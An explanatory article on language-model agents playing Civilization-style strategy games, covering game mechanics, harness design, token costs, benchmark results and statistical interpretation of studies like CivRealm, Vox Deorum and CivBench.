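# Language model agents in Civilization-style strategy games: planning, diplomacy and war

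## The games and what they demand of a player

Civilization is a series of turn-based strategy games in which each player leads a people from its first settlement to the space age. A full game takes a person several hours to several days. Such games are called 4X games because players explore a map, expand across it, exploit its resources and exterminate rivals, although a player can often win with little extermination.

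Since 2024, researchers have had language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write text, play these civilizations. A language model needs software that describes the game to it and turns its answers into moves, and usually also some memory of earlier turns and helper programs for smaller decisions. This surrounding software is called the harness, and the model and harness together are called the agent. An agent may play against other agents, but more often it plays against the game's built-in AI, a computer player that follows hand-written rules.

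### From five units to a hundred

The map is a grid of tiles, most of which are hidden at the start. *Digital Player* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opening in Unciv, a free remake of Civilization V. The player moves a group of settlers to a good spot and founds a capital there. Its people work the surrounding tiles, which yield food and production. Food makes the population grow. Production is used to make buildings, such as libraries that speed up research, and units, the movable pieces: scouts, soldiers, workers who build farms and mines, and settlers who found more cities. Research unlocks technologies one after another, and each one makes new units and buildings available. Culture, which comes mostly from buildings, unlocks policies with lasting bonuses. Every building and unit costs gold to keep, so a player can't build everything.

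Players see only what their own units and cities have discovered. In Freeciv, a free Civilization-style game, each tile is unexplored, currently visible, or under "fog of war". A tile under fog is one the player has explored but can no longer see, so the player knows its terrain but not which units have moved there since.

*CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common set of Freeciv rules under which each player starts with two settlers, two workers and an explorer, so the first turn requires orders for only five units. The player can found a city on the spot and get its output at once, or look around first and perhaps find richer land that yields far more in the long run.

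*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents in Civilization VI, gives an example of a turn from the middle of a game. On turn 87 of 330, the agent, playing as Scythia, is 47 points behind Babylon. A barbarian warrior stands three tiles from settlers who have no escort. The agent orders its mounted archers to shoot the warrior from a distance, which takes away 47 of its 100 health points without any damage to the archers. It then handles its remaining units and city production, and plans to finish off the barbarian next turn and found a new city the turn after that.

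Later turns require the same kinds of orders, but many more of them. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Civilization V player easily has about ten cities and fifty units by mid-game. Its games lasted about 375 turns on average. Players also face new kinds of decisions later on, including space projects and, in Civilization VI, votes in a World Congress.

Qi and colleagues estimate that the number of possible states in Freeciv grows from 10^15 to 10^650, and the number of possible joint actions from 10^4 to 10^166.

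In this estimate, a state is one possible arrangement of a player's own units and cities. By turn 5, each of the two settlers could have moved to any of 121 tiles or founded a city on any of 81, and each city has its own options for building and for working the land. That gives about 50 million arrangements for the pair. Multiplying by about 66,000 for the two workers and 961 for the explorer gives about 3 × 10^15. For the late game, the estimate is based on 100 units and 50 cities. If every unit can stand on any of 1,000 tiles, the units alone have 1,000^100, or 10^300, arrangements. The locations of the cities multiply this by 10^50, and the possible combinations of 20 improvements in each city multiply it by another 10^300.

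A joint action is a complete set of orders for one turn. Qi and colleagues count 19,800 possible joint actions early in the game. A hundred units with ten options each have 10^100 combinations of orders, and fifty cities with twenty things to build have another 10^66 or so, which multiply to about 10^166. This total excludes decisions about research, taxes and diplomacy.

A player who gives the orders one at a time makes 150 choices, each from a menu of ten or twenty items, rather than picking from a list of 10^166 options. Many of these choices are routine, and the difficulty comes more from how they depend on each other. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, divide a Freeciv player's work into six domains (technology, government, diplomacy, city development, expansion and the military) and point out that all six draw on one pool of city production, so a granary in one city means fewer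 soldiers somewhere else.

### Why early advantages compound

A player can use some of that production to enlarge the pool. A city can produce settlers, who found a second city that can produce settlers too. If every city could add another one every 25 turns, a player would go from one city to sixteen in a hundred turns, and a rival who started 25 turns late would have eight. In practice, empires grow more slowly because land runs out and neighbours compete for it. Andrews and colleagues still advised their Civilization VI agents to expand early, with two cities by turn 40, three by turn 60 and four or five by turn 100. They warned that an empire with three cities at turn 100 will struggle to catch up with one that has five.

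In Freeciv, founding more cities temporarily lowers a player's population, which counts towards the score, but later leads to exponential growth in technology and wealth. Qi and colleagues observed that a reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error and contained no language model, kept producing units instead because they raised its score right away.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of positions from recorded Freeciv games to see which position led to the better outcome. Under the standard rules, the position with the higher current score led to the worse outcome in 26 percent of the pairs with distinguishable outcomes. The figure was 55 percent in the first tenth of the game, slightly worse than chance, and 8 percent in the last tenth. This pattern fits the idea that early investment brings its benefits late, but it doesn't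 prove that investment was the cause in any given pair, because a lost war or a rival's good luck can also overturn a lead. An early advantage in these games is the capacity to grow, which the score measures badly.

Freeciv also limits runaway growth by having pirates invade once a player's score passes a threshold. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent that developed faster met the pirates sooner and in some games died earlier than the slower agent.

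### Ways to win, and to lose without a war

Freeciv, as Qi and colleagues set it up, has three victory conditions. A player wins by conquering everyone else or by being the first to launch a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri, and if nobody has done either by the last turn, the highest score wins. Unciv keeps conquest and the spaceship and adds two peaceful routes. A culture victory requires completing five branches of policies and then a utopia project, and a diplomatic victory requires establishing the United Nations and winning its final election. Civilization V likewise has domination (its name for conquest), science, culture and diplomacy victories, with a time limit as the fallback. Civilization VI adds a religious victory, making six including the time limit.

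Only conquest requires a player to fight. The other routes to victory are races, which a player can lose to a rival it has never fought, such as a friendly neighbour who finishes the spaceship first. This risk is greater with religion, because in Civilization VI it spreads from city to city, and the player whose faith has the majority in every civilization wins. Andrews and colleagues told their agents to treat any rival with a majority in most civilizations as a serious threat, even if that rival had taken no military action.

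*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by the developer who built the tools for the Civilization VI benchmark, describes a game played by an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model. The agent had the best trade network on the map, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through the world's cities for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed, and by then it had no peaceful way to stop it. The agent levelled Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305 to block a French cultural victory, but France still won by another route.

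A player has to track every rival's progress toward each type of victory and cannot rely on the score table alone. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a Civilization V benchmark unrelated to the Civilization VI benchmark of the same name, found that the in-game score is a reasonable guide to the winner only when the game ends in domination. Players who win by other routes often do not lead on score.

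### Who can make peace, and who can make war

Any two players in Freeciv are in a diplomatic state with each other, ranging from war to alliance. Between these are ceasefire, which stops the fighting temporarily, armistice, which leads from a ceasefire to lasting peace, and peace itself. Unciv and the commercial games use somewhat different lists, with declarations of friendship, open borders and defence pacts, but these also range from war to alliance.

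Improving diplomatic relations requires both players to agree. In Freeciv, one side opens a negotiation and proposes clauses, which may include technologies, gold or cities, and nothing happens until the other side accepts the treaty. A player can generally worsen relations alone, by cancelling a treaty or declaring war. For their agents in Unciv, Wang and colleagues list how often rivals accepted offers of peace and alliance, but they list only the number of war declarations because those need no acceptance.

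A built-in AI's answer to a diplomatic proposal depends on rules and running totals. In Unciv, long periods of peace improve relations. In Civilization VI, sending a delegation to a rival's court adds points to the relationship, and having a different form of government takes some away. A player can therefore work towards a treaty for many turns before proposing it.

The harness also affects how much control a model has over diplomacy. In Vox Deorum, the model sets a diplomatic persona, a group of settings that make its civilization more or less inclined to attack, befriend or deceive. It cannot declare war or propose a treaty itself; the built-in AI does that. Chen and colleagues note that this can leave the model in a war it has not prepared for.

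### Usually one winner, and still room for cooperation

Civilization is a general-sum game, in which two players can both gain, unlike a zero-sum game such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard example of mutual gain is a research agreement: two civilizations invest together and both gain science. Wang and colleagues write that players without such agreements may fall behind the rest of the world.

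Two players can both gain from an agreement even in a game that usually has a single winner. If only winning counts, all the players' chances add up to 100 percent, so any gain must be matched by a loss, but that loss can fall on players outside the agreement. Suppose four equal players each have a 25 percent chance of winning, and two of them sign an agreement that raises their chances to 30 percent each. The other two drop to 20 percent each. The agreement benefits both partners, at least until the other players have fallen so far behind that each partner is the other's main obstacle.

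The games also aren't always zero-sum. Qi and colleagues describe alliances in Freeciv under which one player's victory doesn't rule out another's. And where researchers compare players by score or survival, several can do well in the same game. But the rules don't provide permanent teams. An ally can later become an enemy, so a player who cooperates has to watch how much stronger the partner is getting.

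### The games as research platforms

Researchers have used four games of this family. Freeciv and Unciv are free and open to modification. Civilization VI and Civilization V are commercial, and researchers use the latter with Vox Populi, a player-made modification (mod) that greatly improves the built-in AI. The improved AI is called VPAI. The projects differ a good deal in how much of the game they leave to the model.

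| Game | Project and year | Researchers | Opponents | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | CivRealm, 2024; SAGA, 2026, runs on it | Qi and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Built-in AI or other agents | Units, cities, technology, government, diplomacy |
| Freeciv | CivHarness, 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Three built-in AI players | City production, research, unit orders |
| Unciv | CivAgent, 2025 | Wang and colleagues | Three other versions of CivAgent | Mainly diplomacy; the game's own rules move the units |
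| Civilization V | Vox Deorum, 2025 | Chen and colleagues | Three VPAI players | Overall strategy, technology, policies, diplomatic persona |
| Civilization V | CivBench (Civ V), 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Seven others, a mix of models and VPAI | Victory target, technology, policies, 34 flavors, diplomatic persona |
| Civilization VI | CivBench (Civ VI), 2026 | Andrews and colleagues | Built-in AI | The whole game, through 76 tools |

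The flavors in the table are numerical weights that shift VPAI's lower-level decisions, for instance towards attacking or settling new cities. In both Civilization V projects, VPAI moves the units and runs the cities, so an agent's result depends partly on how well VPAI plays. An agent in Civilization VI has to order every move itself.

The opponents matter just as much. The four versions of CivAgent played only each other, so the results show which version is best but not whether any of them could beat Unciv's ordinary computer player. Chen and colleagues point out this gap in *Vox Deorum*.

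The experiments do not always use the original game's victory conditions. Wang and colleagues end their matches after at most 250 turns and rank the players by a measure of overall strength. Liu and colleagues play Freeciv for 120 turns and go by the final score. Andrews and colleagues allow every type of victory on one map and only military victory on another.

The models also differ widely in age. The full-game experiments with CivRealm's and CivAgent's agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, while Vox Deorum used two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6. The Civilization V benchmark included Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents in Civilization VI ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play Freeciv.

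## How the game is shown to the model, and what it misses

The language models in these projects don't receive images of the screen, so the harness has to describe the game state in text. It can send a full summary every turn, as Vox Deorum does in Civilization V, or provide information only when the model queries it, as the Civilization VI tools mostly do. Full summaries get very long when the empire is large. Query results stay short, but the model can miss a danger if it doesn't run the query that would reveal it.

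### A full report every turn

The model in Vox Deorum decides once a turn, just after its own civilization has moved, while the other players take their turns. It receives a report in Markdown, a plain-text format with headings and nested lists. Chen and colleagues give every report the same six sections: progress towards each type of victory, current strategies and their alternatives, players, cities, armies, and events since the last decision. The model gets the same information about the world as a human player would.

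Their published example comes from turn 12 of a game as Poland, which has one city, Warsaw. The report begins with the victory conditions. Domination requires four capitals, a cultural victory requires influence over three civilizations, and the science and diplomatic victories open only in later eras. The report then gives the current choices, to aim for culture and expand early, and lists 13 economic and 5 military strategies with advice on when to adopt each. It also includes the 26 numbers that make up the diplomatic persona and four technologies to choose from. Further down, it shows that neighbouring Songhai has a score of 40 to Poland's 43 and no strong feelings about Poland. A Songhai warrior is in the zone around Warsaw, where Poland has a single slinger.

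The report also contains the model's reasons for its last decisions, which are its only memory of earlier turns. On turn 12 the model decided to change nothing, but its reasoning contained a small mistake. It predicted more culture from a monument it called nearly finished, when Warsaw was building a shrine and the model's own earlier note described the monument as already at work.

The mistake did no harm on that turn, but Chen and colleagues saw more harmful ones. Their models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, sometimes switched to a strategy meant for winning wars while they were losing, which made them lose faster. They could also waste resources on a "phony war" with an enemy too far away to matter. These examples are anecdotal, but they show that a model can misjudge facts it has been given.

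### How the reports add up

The Polish report is about 3,900 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the standing instructions add another 1,000. Some of the report is padding, with 43 lines listing resources that Poland does not have. Chen and colleagues report that Markdown and other space-saving measures cut the input by up to two thirds. A single turn late in the game can still take 100,000 tokens.

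Chen and colleagues write that the average input per turn grows linearly as the game goes on, and also that input grows quadratically. Both statements hold if the second refers to the running total. If turn t takes a + bt tokens, where a is the starting length and b is what each further turn adds, the total over T turns is about aT + bT²/2, and the squared term dominates in a long game. For example, with a starting length of 5,000 tokens and 150 more each turn, a game of 200 turns takes about 4 million tokens and a game of 400 turns about 14 million. They also call the growth in output linear, which fits this reading because the models wrote about the same amount each turn, so it was the total that grew linearly.

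Games used an average of 20.35 million input tokens with GPT-OSS-120B and 11.68 million with GLM-4.6. GPT-OSS-120B couldn't make multiple tool calls at once, so it needed more rounds to change several settings in one turn.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so long reports leave less room for a record of earlier turns. Chen and colleagues add that long reports make the models play worse. Money and time were not much of an obstacle. A whole game with GPT-OSS-120B cost less than a dollar at December 2025 prices, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the model needs two seconds to read an average turn's 53,000 tokens and thirteen to write its answer.

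### A game behind 76 tools

Liam Wilkinson, who built the Civilization VI tools, connected the model to the game through a debugging port that the game's developers had left in. According to Glama's *civ6-mcp*, a directory page that carries the project's own description, when the model calls a tool, the server writes a short program, runs it inside the game and turns the result into text. Andrews and colleagues class 27 of the 76 tools as queries about the game's state. Most of the others give orders. No second language model summarises the answers, so the same question in the same position always gets the same reply.

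Wilkinson's blog post, *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, shows what information an agent playing Poland gets on turn 150 of 330. The agent asks for an overview and gets four lines, which list Poland's score of 179, its 628 gold, its three cities and four units, and its current research, education. The overview contains no positions and nothing about any rival. The agent then asks for its units and learns where its two archers, warrior and builder are, and that the warrior and one archer are wounded. The same reply lists two nearby threats from Sumeria, a horseman five tiles away and a man-at-arms two tiles away. The man-at-arms is much stronger than the archers but has only 28 of its 100 health points left.

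The agent then alternates between asking questions and giving orders. When the Scythian agent described earlier shot at the barbarian, the reply gave the estimated damage and then the actual damage. The agent ends the turn by calling a tool named end_turn, which requires a diary entry in five parts: what happened, how the agent compares with its rivals, any trouble with the tools, plans for the next five to ten turns, and predictions.

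An agent can play such a turn competently and still know little about the wider world. Scythia's overview ranks the civilizations by score, but the agent has to ask separately about diplomacy to learn that Babylon's army is 1.6 times as strong as Scythia's, which comes with a warning. The designers put many such warnings into the text, but the agent sees most of them only if it asks the right question.

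The agent gets some local news without asking. According to Glama, end_turn compares the game before and after the turn and reports damaged units, growing cities, finished production and threats near the agent's cities. Wilkinson's claim that the agent "sees nothing until it asks" is therefore a little too strong. The agent does have to ask about its rivals' progress towards victory, but one call to the get_victory_progress tool covers every civilization and all six victory types.

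### Twenty-three games and no ranking

Andrews and colleagues used these tools in April 2026 to run the games for CivBench (Civ VI). They counted a game only if it used the fixed versions of the scenario, instructions and harness, reached a natural end or the turn limit, and left a complete log of tool calls. Twenty-three games qualified: eight each with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, six with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with Kimi K2.5. Nineteen were on an ordinary map at the "Prince" difficulty level. The other four were on a harder, snowflake-shaped map where only a military victory counted.

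Every agent received the same playbook, more than 200 lines of advice that the researchers had refined over ten games. It recommended checking diplomacy, all six kinds of victory and the spread of religion every 20 turns. It also included a warning about the interface: "You only know what you explicitly query." Earlier versions had firm rules of the form "if this happens, do that", which the researchers softened into suggestions to see what the agents would do more or less on their own.

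The agents won three of the 23 games, two with Claude and one with Gemini. Andrews and colleagues rightly decline to rank the models by wins, because if all four were equally good, the wins would still be at least this uneven about half the time (p = 0.53). Final scores don't distinguish the models either, because they differed about as much between games with the same model as between games with different ones. Of the 13 measures they tried, the share of the map explored by turn 100 distinguished the models best, and they treat even that result as exploratory. More games would help, but each one costs $31 to $229 in model fees and takes two to eight hours.

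With so few wins to compare, they turned to the logs, which hold thousands of tool calls per game.

### What the agents didn't check

One of their two new measures, RAG@10, concerns whether agents carry out their own stated plans. The other, the Proactive Monitoring Rate or PMR, concerns how much they look around:

PMR = strategic monitoring calls ÷ all tool calls except infrastructure calls

Monitoring calls query the wider state of the game, such as diplomacy and victory progress. Infrastructure calls, such as end_turn, are left out of both counts. PMR ranged from 0.96 percent to 2.13 percent across the four models.

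A PMR this low doesn't prove neglect. An agent that made all three recommended checks every 20 turns would make 48 such calls in a 320-turn game. If it made 4,000 counted calls in all, its PMR would be 1.2 percent, within the range Andrews and colleagues found. PMR also falls when an agent has more units to move, even if it checks on its rivals just as often. The researchers caution that a higher PMR isn't necessarily better.

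The time between checks is better evidence. The playbook advised checking victory progress every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns, or about four to ten times a game. The tool's description, as listed on Glama, recommends checking every 20 to 30 turns, so the agents that checked most often were nearly following that instruction, while those that checked least often were following neither.

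Andrews and colleagues then went through the 20 games that the agents lost. In all of them, a call to get_victory_progress would have exposed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of the 20, the agent made no such call during the last 20 turns. (The first version of the paper, which Andrews and colleagues posted on 2 September 2026, gave the figure as seven.)

| Model | Defeats with a detectable threat | No check in the last 20 turns |
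|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

Eight misses is roughly what infrequent checking would produce. An agent that checked every 33 turns, regardless of events, would check at least once in about 60 percent of 20-turn stretches. The agents made such a check in 12 of the 20 games, also 60 percent. They don't seem to have become more watchful as defeat approached, and PMR didn't rise towards the end of the games either.

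In the other 12 games, the agent checked during the last 20 turns and still lost. Some of those checks may have come too late to help, since a check one turn before the end is counted the same as one 19 turns before. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that more checking would have prevented any of these losses.

### India and the sensorium effect

Wilkinson's post describes a game in which France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns without the agent noticing. The agent was playing India under Gandhi, a leader suited to religion, and had built a dominant lead in science. It had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. On a schedule of one check every 20 turns, it should have looked at least three times in that period.

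He calls the cause the sensorium effect, after the term for an organism's whole apparatus of perception. A person playing Civilization VI takes in movement on the minimap, notification banners and unit animations all at once, without deciding to look at each of them. An agent that perceives the game through separate tool calls has no screen and learns only what it asks about, so it can miss a religion spreading if it doesn't think to check.

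The description of the effect is plausible, but nobody has tested the comparison with people by having human players use the same 76 tools. They might well forget to check on religion too. Andrews and colleagues also didn't run a simple scripted player through the tools, which would have helped to show how much checking is normal or useful.

### Would automatic alerts fix it?

One could object that the interface is to blame for what the model misses. The harness shows the most important facts in the game only when the model asks for them, which seems designed to trip it up. If the harness printed the victory standings every 20 turns, the model would not have to remember to ask.

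Andrews and colleagues reply that the tools work and the information is there, so the problem is how the agents divide their attention. The facts mostly support them, since the agents knew about the tool, had been advised to use it regularly, and needed only one call out of thousands to see every rival's progress. But the interface also contributes, because an agent following the schedule has to keep track of when it last looked, over hundreds of turns. The playbook's soft wording may matter too. The researchers haven't compared it with the earlier firm rules under controlled conditions, so nobody knows how many of the missed checks a stricter instruction would have prevented.

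Alerts would get the information to the agent. Andrews and colleagues suggest scheduled queries, or an interface that shows critical facts automatically. They present both as untested ideas. Adding alerts looks like a small change, since end_turn already reports local events automatically.

Whether alerts would prevent defeats is much less certain. Agents lost 12 games despite a late check. In Vox Deorum, progress towards victory comes at the top of every report, yet the models still misjudged wars that they could read about. The comparison is loose because the game, the models and the division of labour were all different, but it suggests that some failures would remain even if agents missed no checks.

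Adding alerts would also change the benchmark from a test of whether an agent keeps watch without a prompt to a test of whether it understands a warning and responds usefully. PMR would lose most of its meaning, because an agent that already had the standings would have little reason to ask for them. Its PMR could fall even as it became better informed.

The alert's designer would also take over part of the player's job by deciding in advance what counts as a threat and how early to raise it. A warning that a rival's religion holds a majority in most civilizations could come too late to stop it, while warnings about every converted city would soon be too frequent to be useful. A regular printout of the standings avoids that choice but brings back some of the length of Vox Deorum's reports.

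A milder change would be to remind the agents that 20 turns have passed since the last check, without giving them any information about their rivals. Researchers could run the agents from the same saved games with no reminder, with the reminder, and with the full standings. If the reminder alone restored the checks, the agents had probably been losing track of time. If they ignored it, they were giving the check a low priority. If they received the full standings and still lost just as often, the missed checks were not causing the losses.

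## Dividing decisions between the model and other software

A player with fifty units and ten cities has to issue dozens of orders a turn, and a language model takes time and money to produce each answer. The designer of a harness therefore has to decide which orders to leave to other software. In 2024, Qi and colleagues put language models in charge of individual units in Freeciv, and the models' civilizations collapsed. A year later, Chen and colleagues gave the model a limited set of strategic choices in Civilization V, left the rest to VPAI, and got results close to VPAI's own. The two studies used different games and different models, so the improvement may not be due to the delegation.

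### A separate model for every unit

CivRealm came with two language agents, both running on GPT-3.5-turbo. In the simpler one, BaseLang, every unit has its own instance of the model, with its own record of past turns. Qi and colleagues first tried to have one agent control everything, but the model couldn't take in enough text at once to plan far ahead for any unit.

Each instance sees the five-by-five square of tiles around its unit. It writes a thought about what to do, then its reasoning, then a command. The command either picks one of the actions available to the unit or searches a database that holds a Freeciv manual and notes from earlier play. When the record of past turns gets too long, the harness replaces part of it with a summary.

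A settler run this way can assess whether the land in front of it is good, but it may not account for another settler heading for the same valley from four tiles away, or for the civilization needing soldiers more than another city.

The other agent, Mastaba, adds a level of command. At the start of each turn, an instance called the advisor reads a summary of the whole country, including counts of its own and foreign units and cities and whether anyone is invading. The advisor writes suggestions, which the harness copies into the prompts of all the other instances. Those instances also get a larger area of the map than BaseLang's do. It spans fifteen by fifteen tiles, condensed into nine blocks, with full detail only for the block around the unit. Instances controlling settlers, workers and explorers get instructions with examples specific to their roles. Each instance still picks its own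 unit's action, so the advisor's suggestions aren't binding.

Both agents played 50 full games, five on each of ten maps. Mastaba's civilizations had more people, more military units and higher scores. In the games Qi and colleagues illustrate, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. They plotted scores over the course of the game but didn't include a table of final figures, so it's hard to measure the advantage exactly.

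Neither agent got far. Mastaba's faster growth brought the pirates earlier, and it couldn't fight them off. The advisor's summary covers invasions, so a lack of information doesn't explain this well. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble identifying the most critical issue and balancing the different parts of the game. Mastaba's structure may also have contributed. When pirates land, the soldiers have to be divided among the cities, but each soldier's instance reads the same advice and decides separately.

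### An agent that learned from rewards

Qi and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent is a single neural network that receives the game state as arrays of numbers and controls the whole civilization. It first chooses a type of action (a unit order, a city order, a government decision or ending the turn), then the particular unit or city, and then what it should do.

This agent succeeded about 90 percent of the time at some of CivRealm's mini-games, which are short exercises with one aim each. One such exercise was choosing which tiles a city should work so that it finishes a wonder sooner. The agent struggled with mini-games where the reward came late. In the full game, more than two million steps of training raised its score, but mostly because it overproduced units, as described earlier.

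The training set-up may have encouraged this. Each order counts as one step, and Qi and colleagues report episodes of 125 steps. If each of the five starting units gets one order and ending the turn takes another step, 125 steps cover about 20 turns, which is hardly long enough for a new city to produce as much as it took to found. The agent also received rewards only at the end of a turn, which Qi and colleagues note can teach an agent to end turns instead of doing useful work.

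Qi and colleagues did not directly compare this agent's full-game score with those of the language agents, so there is no ranking of the three. Their failures look different, though. The learning agent never learned that having more cities helps. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data presumably included plenty about the value of expansion, and the agents built on it did found cities, but they could not use that general knowledge to coordinate a defence. Qi and colleagues suggested combining the two approaches.

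### Strategy for the model, tactics for VPAI

The idea of putting a learner on top of a conventional program is older than language models. *Terra Nova* (2025), which introduces a research environment modelled on Civilization V, describes a 2010 program by Amato and Shani that learned to choose among four styles of play in Civilization IV. A pre-programmed controller carried out the chosen style.

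Vox Deorum replaces the learner with a language model and gives it many more options. VPAI has a strategic part, which sets the civilization's aims, and a tactical part, which works out what each unit and city should do. Chen and colleagues switched off the strategic part for the decisions the language model makes and left the tactical part unchanged.

| What the model chooses | Options | How the choice takes effect |
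|---|---|---|
| Grand strategy | Culture, United Nations, spaceship or conquest | Mostly through flavors |
| Economic and military strategies | Named strategies such as "EarlyExpansion" or "LosingWars" | Mostly through flavors |
| Next technology | Those currently available | Directly |
| Next policy | Those currently available | Directly |
| Diplomatic persona | 26 numbers | Through VPAI's diplomatic rules |

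The model makes these choices through tool calls and has to give a reason for each. It can set the technology, policy and persona in any order. Its turn ends when it sets the strategy or chooses to leave everything as it is.

Flavors work because VPAI's tactical part is mostly a set of search algorithms that compare possible actions and choose the one with the highest value. A flavor is a weight in that comparison. In a much simplified example, suppose a settler is worth 40 and a library 50, so VPAI builds the library. A strategy that multiplies the value of settlers by 1.5 raises the settler to 60, and VPAI builds that instead. If enemies were approaching and city walls were worth 90, VPAI would build the walls with or without that strategy.

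The real strategies change several weights at once. "LosingMoney" makes VPAI less likely to expand its army and more likely to build buildings that earn money. "WinningWars" makes it more likely to attack, and "EmpireDefenseCritical" makes it prioritize the homeland.

The Polish game described earlier shows how loose this control is. "EarlyExpansion" was in force on turn 12. It is described as substantially favouring settlers at the expense of short-term development, but Warsaw was building a shrine, with two turns to go. The model can't order Warsaw to train settlers. When VPAI does train some, it also chooses their destinations and routes.

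In the Civilization V benchmark of April 2026, Chen and colleagues let the models set the flavors directly. There are 34 flavors, of which eighteen are military, nine are economic and seven cover other development, such as religion, wonders and espionage. This gives the model finer control, but the settings are harder to interpret. "WinningWars" comes with a description and advice on when to use it, whereas the researchers ask what an offense value of 75 means. The models often responded by changing a value a little and watching what VPAI did.

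### From a number to a war

A setting's effect on the game is easiest to trace for the diplomatic persona, because Recursive, one of VPAI's developers, has documented it. *Vox Populi Diplomacy Guides*, a series of forum posts last updated in September 2025, lists the decisions that each persona value affects.

Suppose the model is playing Poland and its plan is to take land from neighbouring Songhai. On turn 12, it raises Poland's boldness from 5 to 9 and its war bias from 2 to 9.

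In most situations, VPAI underestimates other players' military strength by 3 percent for each point of boldness. It counts an army with a true strength of 100 as 85 at a boldness of 5, and as 73 at 9. Boldness also raises VPAI's target number of offensive units, and a higher war bias strengthens its preference for a standing army, so Warsaw will probably start training more soldiers.

VPAI then picks one of seven approaches to Songhai: war, hostile, deceptive, guarded, afraid, neutral or friendly. It scores each approach on circumstances, such as border disputes and shared friends and enemies, and adds the persona's bias for that approach, often many times over. Only the differences between the biases affect the choice. Poland's war bias was 2, the lowest of the seven and eight points below its guarded bias of 10. It is now 9, one point below guarded and above all the others.

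If war scores highest, VPAI may declare it and march the army towards Songhai, choosing the targets and moving each unit. It may also stay at peace, because the circumstances can outweigh the biases. The persona applies to every rival at once, so VPAI could target the Iroquois instead. The 2026 benchmark added a separate modifier for each rival, from −100 to 100, so a model can single out Songhai, but it still cannot order an attack.

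Unlike VPAI, the model can change its persona in the middle of a game. GLM-4.6 did so 6.3 times per 100 turns and GPT-OSS-120B 2.7 times.

### 2,327 games

To test this arrangement, Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete games on "tiny" maps with four players. Three were always ordinary VPAI players. The fourth seat went to VPAI in 919 games, to GPT-OSS-120B in 983 and to GLM-4.6 in 425. The game assigned civilizations at random from a pool of 43, all victory types were available, and play could last up to 500 turns. The researchers excluded games that crashed permanently or in which a model server failure left 15 or more consecutive turns without strategic decisions.

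| Player in the tested seat | Survival rate | Win rate relative to VPAI | Score ratio relative to VPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPAI | 97.3% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.5% | −2.65 points (p = 0.182) | +1.3% (p = 0.373) |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.6% | −1.61 points (p = 0.534) | +1.8% (p = 0.333) |

The score ratio divides the tested player's best score by the highest score of any player in that game. Both comparisons adjust for the civilization a player drew, which mattered far more than who was playing it. Drawing Songhai raised the chance of winning by 31.7 percentage points compared with the average civilization, and drawing Babylon lowered it by 19 percentage points.

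A p-value of 0.182 means that if GPT-OSS-120B and VPAI were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 18 percent of such experiments. None of the four differences is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent threshold, and Chen and colleagues describe the results as a statistical tie.

### What a statistical tie leaves open

A tie in this sense means that the experiment didn't detect a difference, though one may still exist. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how large it could be. For GPT-OSS-120B, an effect of −2.65 points with a p-value of 0.182 implies a standard error of about 2 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6.5 points worse than VPAI to 1.2 points better. For GLM-4.6, which played fewer games, the interval runs from about 6.7 points worse to 3.5 points better.

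Four equal players would each win about 25 percent of their games. A player who is 6.5 points worse would win 18.5 percent, or roughly a quarter fewer games. The data don't rule out a gap that large, but they also don't rule out that GPT-OSS-120B is slightly better than VPAI. The regression for win rates included a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero, so the true gaps could be a little larger than the published ones.

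To show that two players are practically equal, a researcher decides beforehand the largest difference that would be negligible, then checks that the whole confidence interval fits within that limit. With a limit of 3 points either way, this would take about 1,600 games per player, even if the measured difference were exactly zero.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have been too small, but believe the conclusion holds because the models came out slightly below VPAI on wins and slightly above it on score. This is weak support, because two noisy differences in opposite directions don't make either one more precise. Score, as noted earlier, is also a reasonable guide to the winner only in domination games. GPT-OSS-120B leaned heavily towards domination, so its score may overstate how well it played. The researchers also mention a less favourable explanation, that the models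 may have had trouble turning a strong position into a victory.

The safest reading is that neither model was much better or worse than VPAI's strategic part on small maps. That is still respectable for general-purpose models with a simple prompt and almost no memory, since volunteers have been improving VPAI for more than a decade.

### How much of the skill belongs to VPAI

All four players in these games used the same tactical software, so the experiment compares two ways of setting strategy. A model that ties with VPAI has matched it only at setting strategy.

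The survival rates in particular are weak evidence of how well the models play. A civilization can probably survive a good deal of mediocre strategy if the software commanding its units is competent, and Vox Deorum had no test player with random or fixed strategic settings to measure how much. The 2026 benchmark added such a player, called "Null", which did worse than every model, so strategy does have some effect.

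The models' choices also clearly affected the game. VPAI completes one branch of policies before it starts the next. Both models switched between branches far more, although their instructions recommended finishing one first. Later in the game, GPT-OSS-120B was 36.1 percentage points less likely than VPAI to adopt the Freedom ideology and 23.5 points more likely to adopt Order. GLM-4.6 was similar, at 30.4 points less likely and 24.2 points more likely. Because the tactical software was the same, these differences most likely came from the models, but they don't show whether the models played well.

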